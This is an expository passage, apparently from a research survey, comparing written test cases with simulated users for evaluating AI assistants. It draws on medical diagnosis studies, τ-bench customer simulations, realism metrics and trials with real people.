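If an assistant gets the diagnosis wrong when it has every fact, poor questioning can't be the reason. Kimi-K2.5, the best of the fifteen models Mohamed and colleagues tested, missed the diagnosis in 28% of the complete records. A wrong diagnosis in conversation is harder to interpret because the assistant may have lacked medical knowledge or may only have been missing a fact about the patient.

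Written cases can also show when an assistant commits to an answer it shouldn't. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Withholding an answer in such cases is a different skill from knowing when to stop asking questions, but it is much easier to test.

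The main strength of a written case is that a tester can change one detail and nothing else, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did when they varied the patient's gender and added a relative's reassurance. Suppose a tester adds "Her husband says it's only a migraine" to the headache case, and the assistant recommends an ambulance in 80 of 100 runs, compared with 90 of 100 without the sentence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, and nothing else in the case changed, so the sentence is probably the cause. The result applies only to this case, so the tester would need many different cases to show a general tendency.

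The tester also has to choose a detail that shouldn't affect the advice. Changing a patient's sex from male to female, for example, shouldn't change the advice about a sudden headache with a stiff neck, but it should change the advice about lower abdominal pain, because the patient might be pregnant.

The same comparison is harder in a conversation because the added sentence changes what happens next. After hearing about the husband, the assistant might ask about past migraines instead of how the pain began, and the woman would never mention the sudden onset. The assistant would then give wrong advice because it lacked that fact, even if it gave the husband's opinion no weight. The husband's remark still caused the error, but teaching the assistant to distrust relatives wouldn't fix it. Conversations also diverge by chance, so the tester needs more runs to detect the same effect.

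Mohamed and colleagues tried to make this kind of causal comparison by giving the same medical record to AI patients with different levels of education. Models diagnosed the most educated patients correctly about 7 to 8 points more often than the least educated. Because the underlying facts were the same, Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to how the patients communicate.

But the patients' prompts differed in more than style. The most educated patient has medical training, replies in five to eight sentences and may suggest diagnoses, although a general rule in the prompt forbids medical conclusions. The least educated patient speaks in short, simple sentences. So some of the gap may come from how much each patient revealed.

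A tester can regain some of this control by keeping the conversation identical up to the changed message and comparing only the assistant's next reply. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) uses a related design, presenting the same case in controlled steps to study how the timing of evidence affects a model's diagnosis.

### Failures that both methods can miss

Correct advice can fail because the user misunderstands it. A written test ends with the answer, and most medical conversations with AI patients end with the diagnosis, so neither shows whether the user would then call an ambulance or wait until Monday. Bean and colleagues' trial with members of the public, covered in a later section, shows that what users do with the advice matters.

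A tester could ask the simulated user at the end what she plans to do. However, a language model will probably understand the advice better than many patients would, so the prompt would have to specify the misunderstanding. For example, she might confuse a daily dose with a single one and be too embarrassed to ask. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital, varies the simulated patients' traits and checks whether conversations marked as complete ended properly.

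Tests with simulated users can also miss failures that make real users leave. An assistant that asks fifteen questions before mentioning an ambulance may score well with an AI patient who answers all of them, while a real person in pain might give up after four. Evidence from sales suggests that simulated users are too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

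An AI patient that is too agreeable hides other failures. The psychologists working on MindEval found that its patients were quick to share information and accept suggestions, so the test provides little evidence of how an assistant handles someone who resists. Pombal and colleagues also left out patients at immediate risk of harming themselves, because in early trials the models either responded safely every time or refused to take part. Written cases can cover such emergencies without a model playing the patient.

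### Failures that the test creates

A simulated user can invent a fact that makes a good assistant fail. In Gong and colleagues' test, a basic AI patient had a hallucination rate of 12.9%, which their safeguards cut to 4.9%. If that is the rate per reply and the errors are independent, about 45% of 12-reply conversations would contain at least one invented fact. Many of these inventions would be harmless, but an invented fever could lead an assistant to investigate the wrong disease.

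A simulated patient that won't answer a fair question can do similar damage. Mohamed and colleagues told their AI patient to say "I am not sure about that" when asked about a symptom missing from the record, yet they counted "No" as the correct reply to such a question when choosing a model to play the patient. A woman with a headache normally knows whether she has vomited. If she keeps saying she isn't sure, the assistant can't rule anything out, and a judge may then penalise it for hedging. Accuracy varied by only two points when they changed the model playing the patient, but all the models had the same instructions, so that check couldn't detect a fault in them.

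Simulated users also lose track of their task. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that 137 of 500 tasks failed with an ordinary simulated user, although the assistant chose the right tool more than 99.9% of the time. About half of the simulated user's errors involved skipping a step, doing steps out of order or switching to a fallback too early. A better simulator reduced the failures to 34. The problem was much smaller in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which found simulated-user errors serious enough to make a correct assistant fail in only 4 of 194 conversations.

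Excluding every failure caused by a user would make an evaluation less realistic, because real users make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that an assistant succeeded with real people 61% of the time, or 75% excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment. The 75% figure measures the assistant's own errors more fairly, but the 61% figure is closer to what users experienced. A simulated user's mistakes are useful only if they resemble those of real people. Some simulated users' mistakes help the assistant instead of hindering it. *SEATauBench* (2026) labels the two kinds separately but combines them in its published figures.

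If the answer key is wrong, both methods record correct answers as failures. Mohamed and colleagues present one conversation, about a four-year-old boy with leukaemia, as an example of settling on a diagnosis too early. The assistant chose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, but the key lists acute myeloid leukaemia. The cancer cells in the record tested positive for CD19, CD10, CD22 and CD20 and negative for myeloperoxidase, a pattern typical of lymphoblastic leukaemia. The assistant was probably right, and the same answer would also have been marked wrong on the written case.

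### Failures and where they appear

| Failure | Visible in a written case? | Visible with a simulated user? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing medical knowledge | Yes | Partly; a missing fact looks the same | Mohamed and colleagues: the best model missed 28% of diagnoses with complete records |
| Undue influence of one detail | Yes | Only with many runs, since later turns change too | Mohamed and colleagues: a gap of 7 to 8 points by education, but more than style varied |
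| Choosing an answer when none is right | Yes | Yes, if the judge allows "I don't know" | Handler and colleagues: 55% to 81% of questions with the correct option removed |
| Essential question not asked | No | Yes | Gong and colleagues: the best model matched about 52% of the expert list |
| Earlier error carried forward | No | Yes, but easy to confuse with harder questions | Munnangi and Savage: 35% to 44% wrong after a wrong answer, with little sign that the first error caused the second |
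| Worse support as the conversation lengthens | No | Yes | Pombal and colleagues: lower on all five scales at 40 messages than at 20 |
| Correction acknowledged but not acted on | Only if the text includes an earlier answer and a correction | Yes | Lin and colleagues: 93.5% acknowledged and 86.4% revised, on coding tasks |
| User misunderstands correct advice | No | Only if the test checks what the user understood | Bean and colleagues' trial with real people |
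| User leaves early | No | Rarely; simulated users tend to stay | *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*: 75% still deliberating after a pitch, against 45% of real customers |
| False failure caused by the simulated user | Cannot happen | Looks like the assistant's error until someone reads the conversation | *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*: 137 of 500 tasks |
| False failure caused by a wrong answer key | Looks like the assistant's error | Looks like the assistant's error | Mohamed and colleagues: the leukaemia case |

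## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Simulated users tend to write more, stay more polite, reveal facts sooner and complain less than real people. An assistant therefore usually succeeds more often with a simulated user than with a person. The most direct evidence comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which had 451 people and 31 AI-simulated users play the same customers.

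### The same customers, played by people

The customers came from 165 tasks in τ-bench, the shop and airline test that gives each customer hidden instructions. American adults recruited online read the instructions, played the customer in a chat and then answered a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task. The human and simulated customers all talked to the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2.

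In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and mentioned that it didn't have the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the participant needed eight. In another task, the assistant looked up the wrong flight booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to a request about bags.

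Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their results, which come from counting words and text patterns in all the customers' messages. They grouped the counts under four headings. Style includes length, politeness and the use of dashes. Information covers how many order numbers and similar details each message contains, and how much the customer says at the start. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. Reaction to error covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

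For each count, they compared the simulated users' figure M with the people's figure H, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The similarity score is 100 when the two figures are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

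| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressing doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Because the formula depends on ratios, small changes in rare behaviours can greatly affect the similarity score. In a smaller test, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, which gave a similarity score of 0. A different prompt raised GPT-5-mini's figure to 1.0%, and the score rose to 89.

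The counts for reaction to error also include every message, not just those that follow a mistake by the assistant, so they show how often a customer sounds annoyed but not what provoked it.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues average the similarities under each heading. Their User-Sim Index is the average of these four scores and two others. One measures how closely the assistant's success rates with the simulated user match its success rates with people, and the other how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's.

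| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to error | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **61.7** | **62.0** |

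The 92.7 in the column for people comes from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so it is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulated users, at 76.0. UserLM-8B is a small model trained on real users' messages to write similar ones.

Style accounts for the largest part of the gap, but some of the style counts have little to do with how hard a customer is to help. GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people. Dashes are one of eight style counts, so deleting the extra ones would raise the style score by about 12 points and the whole index by about two, without making the assistant's job any harder.

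A simulated user's survey answers matter when it also acts as the judge. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and 18% for the overall rating. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, in up to 77.8% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers volunteering information, cooperating after mistakes and never getting truly frustrated. That is plausible, but they didn't change one habit at a time, so we can't tell from their study which matters most.

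The real gap may be wider, because the researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort and followed the instructions. Real customers aren't screened this way. On the other hand, the participants weren't spending their own money, and a customer with a refund at stake might explain the problem more carefully.

### Stronger models are not reliably better simulators

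Zhou and colleagues also compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stronger models were clearly more realistic as customers only in OpenAI's GPT family, where scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be clear, patient and helpful assistants, and those traits are unusual in an annoyed customer.

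Newer models seem to have the same problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did.

This comparison may exaggerate the gap. Phan and colleagues say the assistant was GPT-5.5, but their figure for people is identical to that of Zhou and colleagues, whose participants talked to GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the roughly 20-point difference comes from the simulated users having a better assistant.

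### How simulated users react to a bad assistant

A realistic simulated user should behave differently when the assistant is bad. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two assistants for clothes shopping, a helpful one and one that misread keywords, drifted into trivia and searched the catalogue badly. In 4,146 conversations, 897 people shopped with one or the other, then rated how they had felt at each turn. Their average frustration score was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

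The researchers then built three simulated users from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was a model they had trained on the real conversations. In the main test, the second and third had examples only of people talking to the good assistant, but then talked to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. In *ConvApparel*, a summary for general readers, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the first stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though the researchers had instructed it to quit if it became too annoyed.

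A language model rated the frustration, so the ratings cover only what shows in the text. When the same model rated the real conversations, its scores agreed only weakly with the shoppers' own (a rank correlation of 0.17). Human raters reading the conversations did no better, at 0.12. The study also used only one kind of bad assistant, so a simulated user that passes might still react oddly to an assistant that is rude or repeats itself.

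### Can an assistant tell?

An assistant that recognised a simulated user might behave differently during the test. Meshi and colleagues tested whether a separate model could tell simulated users from human ones by reading finished conversations, though they didn't ask the shopping assistants themselves whether they noticed anything. Without training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 57% of the time. Always answering "human" would have been right about 54% of the time, because the collection held more human conversations than simulated ones. After training on about 6,000 labelled conversations, the model was right 99% of the time.

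Even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words reached 92%. There are therefore many clues, and an assistant could in principle learn them if its training included many simulated conversations. These results don't show whether current assistants notice the clues. Flash-Lite is a small model, and a stronger one might notice them without training.

Fooling a detector is also weak evidence of realism. A detector that had learned only from the simulated user with written instructions classified 96% of the trained user's conversations as human, but one that had learned from the trained user's conversations identified all of them in the test.

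### Why one convincing transcript is not enough

Suppose that, of 100 real patients with the headache in this case, 30 would say unprompted that the pain came on suddenly, 50 would say it only if asked, and 20 wouldn't say it at all. If a tester runs the case 100 times and the simulated patient says it in her first message every time, the test leaves out the 70 patients who are hardest to help. A judge who read the transcripts one by one would have no reason to object, because some real patients do say this and each transcript is believable.

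A tester has to compare groups to find this kind of fault. One way is to calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares. Here the differences are 70, 50 and 20 points, so the distance is 70 points, which means 70% of the simulated patients would have to behave differently for the groups to match.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used this and similar measures in a method called realsim. They collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 fields, including health, travel and job applications. A model summarised what each person wanted, and seven simulated users then pursued the same goals. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features, such as the user's intent, emotions, feedback and spelling mistakes.

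| Measure | Real users | UserLM | GPT-5.2, generic persona | GPT-5.2, persona written for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 150 | 90 | 659 | 2,102 |
| Distance from real users: feedback | – | 6.7 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Distance from real users: personal details | – | 22.7 | 58.0 | 91.5 |

Simulated users praised the chatbot far more often than real users did and told it more about themselves. When Liu and colleagues gave three models a detailed persona, such as someone who has just learned that they have diabetes, all three shared even more personal information. The models seem to treat the persona as a set of details to mention, whereas a real person with diabetes may never bring up their job or family.

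The differences also depended on the field. People applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, but GPT-4o-mini, when simulating them, kept asking for advice on how to do it. An assistant tested with GPT-4o-mini would therefore get too few requests to fix a CV and many for career advice.

Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) point out in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* that developers often test health chatbots on cooperative, articulate simulated patients. In 2,053 real conversations with a chatbot, they found that patients varied in how they communicated and expressed emotions. A simulated patient with one standard manner can't represent that variety, however natural it sounds.

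*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and gave background, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were distributed across these groups. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ.

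Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulated users differed from real ones by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM). On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced terse, businesslike users and produced too many who greeted the assistant and thanked it warmly.

Group comparisons can also miss differences between simulated and real users. In ConvApparel, the simulated users that learned from real conversations came fairly close to people on many overall statistics, yet the detector identified nearly all of their conversations as simulated. A tester needs to check both group statistics and individual transcripts.

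### Better prompts and real people's habits

The easiest fix to try is telling the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model used even more dashes. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

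Instructions about emotion can also change the test in different ways, depending on the model playing the user. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that when τ-bench described a customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B typed stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o only wrote that it was upset.

Zhu and colleagues tried replacing such descriptions with real people's habits. They used public chatbot logs to make 7,275 profiles, each a list of instructions illustrated with one person's own words. One profile includes instructions to leave out final punctuation in one-line replies and to write "hmm" when hesitating. GPT-4o then judged whether a simulated conversation matched the same person's real one on five features. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

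Profiles improved the match more than the overall averages suggest, because technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four features, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style remained the hardest to match, at 26.2%, because GPT-4o struggled to write messily even when told to.

On τ-bench, adding the profiles lowered the assistant's success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Depending on which model played the customer, the change ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but some of the failures look like faults in the simulated user. In one case, the customer was supposed to cancel two bookings and leave other passengers alone. Given a terse profile, the customer told the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", and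 the assistant cancelled four. A real person who wanted to keep the other bookings would probably have named the two to cancel.

### Training a model to be a user

UserLM was trained, rather than just prompted, to write what a user would write next, using WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It came closest to real users on five of the seven distances in realsim, and on the writing tasks in the comparison by Mehri and colleagues.

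Both results probably make UserLM look better than it is, because both tests used conversations from WildChat, some of which may have been in its training data. Liu and colleagues also followed its developers' advice to reject messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which helps keep message length realistic regardless of what the model has learned.

UserLM did much worse on τ-bench, where it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. It included 4.8 order numbers and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. HumanLM-opinion, another trained simulator, matched the best models on the coding tasks of Mehri and colleagues but scored 46.9 on the index, the lowest of all 31.

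These results can be partly reconciled because the tests require different things of the user. In the coding and writing tests, the user has a loosely described goal and can pursue it in many ways. A τ-bench customer has to remember names, order numbers and conditions, and reveal them correctly. Zhou and colleagues think the trained simulators were too weak at following such instructions. Tests of medical assistants also need simulated users who report details correctly, because a patient who sounds real but gets the case wrong makes the score meaningless.

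Mehri and colleagues tried to bring simulated users closer to real ones without further training. They picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation, hoping that each would supply behaviour the other lacked. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, about a tenth of the way to the divergence between two sets of real users. Mixing UserLM with either of those models reduced the divergence on writing from 0.411 to 0.401. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which already behaved alike, gave a worse result than Gemma alone.

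The most ambitious attempt to make simulated users behave like real ones is MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained a fairly small model on people's messages, then on 2,155 conversations whose users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. It scored higher on the User-Sim Index than the leading general-purpose models they tested, so DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 76.0 may no longer be the highest.

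Phan and colleagues also found that the assistant's success rate was more realistic with trained simulators. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was within 10.3 points of that with every trained simulator, but at least 14.9 points off with every untrained model. A simulator can lower the success rate either by being as demanding as a real customer or by muddling its own instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested four trained simulators, and the assistant succeeded less often with each of them than with people. They suspected that the simulators were muddling their instructions.

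## Do results with simulated users predict results with real people?

Simulated users can be easier to help than real people and still be useful for predicting results with them. If every assistant scored 15 points higher with simulated users than with people, on every kind of case, a tester could subtract 15 points to get the score with people. Prediction fails when the difference varies between cases or between assistants. It usually varies in the studies that have checked, but simulators trained on real conversations have predicted people's results better than simulators that only follow a prompt.

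### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues tested the same assistants with real people and with simulated patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

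Participants played the patient and had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the three models.

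| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

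On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. (For example, this difference in odds would raise a success rate of 33% to about 46%.) People using the models did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care.

The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% is a little unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Each answer could give only one level of care, and the gap on that question was much smaller, with 56.3% for the models alone and at most 44.2% for people using them. For Llama 3, that gap could be due to chance.

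### Where the right answers got lost

In the table, the share of cases with a relevant condition falls twice. It fell by about 26 percentage points on average between the complete scenario and the conversation, because the models knew less or misread what they were told. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To find out how the first loss happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person playing a patient with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which led to narrow answers. The models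 also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in two others it started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as it received more information.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants said they trusted the model because of how it came across, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

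### Simulated patients in the same trial

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms. It talked to each of the three assistants ten times about each scenario, then answered the same two questions as the participants.

These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They did far better than people on both. On the level of care they did as well as the models alone, so having to talk to the assistant did not seem to lower their accuracy. Their choices were also much too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated patient chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none, whereas people given the same scenario and assistant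 disagreed with one another.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients' scores, though too high, could still show which scenarios people would find hard. For each assistant, they fitted a straight line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point with simulated patients went with an extra point with people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation. The slopes for conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated patients' scores did not predict where people would succeed.

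On the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, which the paper calls "only weakly predictive". That undersells them. A slope is small whenever one set of scores is much more spread out than the other, and the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. A correlation doesn't have this problem, and it can be worked out from the slope b, its standard error s and the number of scenarios n:

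t = b / s

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

For GPT-4o, the slope has a margin of error of 0.25. With ten scenarios, that implies a standard error of about 0.11, a t-statistic of 3.0, and a correlation of about 0.7.

| Assistant | Level of care: slope | Level of care: correlation | Conditions: slope | Conditions: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.7 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 | −0.4 |
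| Command R+ | 0.20 | 0.4 | −0.01 | 0.0 |

With only ten scenarios, these correlations are very rough (the 0.7 could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.9). The simulated patients seem to have predicted fairly well the scenarios in which people would choose the right place to seek care, but not at all which scenarios they would understand. The likely reason is the second loss, since GPT-4o can recognise the best of several suggested diagnoses even when it is told it has no medical knowledge, and the participants couldn't.

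### How far the trial reaches

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would too. A stronger model might reduce the first loss by asking for the missing symptoms, but it would reduce the second only if it also made its main suggestion clearer to the user. Exam scores can't show whether users would do better, because in several cases the 2024 models scored over 80% on exam questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right.

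The trial also tested only one simulated patient, which had no disclosure rule, no false beliefs, and no instruction to misunderstand advice. The result is strong evidence against simple simulated patients of this kind, which were common in medical tests at the time, but much weaker evidence against the more elaborate ones described earlier.

A repeat with newer models and several simulators would be more informative than further argument. A registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a completed randomised trial in China that addresses much the same question with real people. It compares people using a language model with people using an ordinary internet search to diagnose common illnesses and decide where to seek care.

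### Shop customers in four countries

Outside medicine, Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the shop customers in τ-bench. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both the customer and the assistant, and grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and each participant did four of them with the same assistant.

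To measure how well the simulated customers predicted the results with people, they adapted a formula for checking whether forecasts match outcomes:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

Hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, Sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level. The score would be 0 if the two success rates matched at every level.

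With American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The simulation was least accurate on two groups of tasks, and no single correction could fix both. It underestimated people on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, since they succeeded 30.8% of the time, and overestimated them on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, since they succeeded 39.0% of the time.

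The error also depended on who the participants were. The American participants were either white people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
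| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 of the Vernacular speakers were that old. Because race and dialect were closely linked in this sample, the study can't show whether the assistant had trouble with the dialect itself. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

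The prediction also depends on which model plays the customer. Changing that model moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to nine points, so a tester who had worked out how much to subtract for one simulated customer would have to recalculate it for another.

Even when simulated and real users produce similar scores, their conversations may fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant was to blame for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. Some of those human mistakes may come from having to follow someone else's instructions, which real customers don't do. But a developer who worked only from the simulated failures would spend a lot of time fixing the assistant's own mistakes and little on helping customers who are vague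 or confused.

### Could chance explain the mismatch?

Sorting tasks by their simulated results puts some of them in the wrong level by chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% with the simulated customer will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and end up in the 0% level. If tasks in the extreme levels were run again with the same simulated customer, their results would tend to be closer to the average. Results with real people would show the same shift even if the simulated customer were perfect.

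A rough calculation shows how strong the pull is. If the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task that succeeded in k of five runs has an expected true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

For the 0% level, the expected rate is 14%. People scored 30.8%, so chance could account for nearly half of the gap between them and the simulated customers. For the 60% level, the expected rate is 57% and people scored 39.0%, so chance explains almost none of the gap. If anything, chance should have raised the score, because simulated customers succeeded on about 68% of all the shop tasks, and a level at 60% should drift up towards that average. The objection therefore holds for the hardest tasks but not for the moderate ones, although with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could change the result considerably.

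By the same calculation, a perfect simulated customer would have a calibration error of about 9 points. The error was not far above that for speakers of Standard American English, at 11.7, but well above it for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3. Both groups faced the same 18 tasks, so chance in the sorting can't have produced the difference in their success.

Chance variation between runs undermines a smaller finding. When the researchers made the simulated customer less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulated customer behaves. But if the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly, about 11 of 18 would change level if the original five runs were repeated unchanged. A cleaner design would sort the tasks using one set of simulated runs and compare people with a second set.

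### A more favourable result

The best-known evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations, each between one of 107 people and one of nine assistants. The assistant either tutored the person through a maths problem or helped them write a document such as an email or a blog post, and the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation, and a judge model rated the assistant.

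With a basic prompt, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. When the prompt also included a profile of the person, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile could include what the person already understood, how long their messages were and how they reacted to suggestions. Simulating users this way cost less than 3% as much as paying people.

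These figures compare 27 groups of conversations, each covering one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document. Grouping the same conversations in other ways gives quite different results.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

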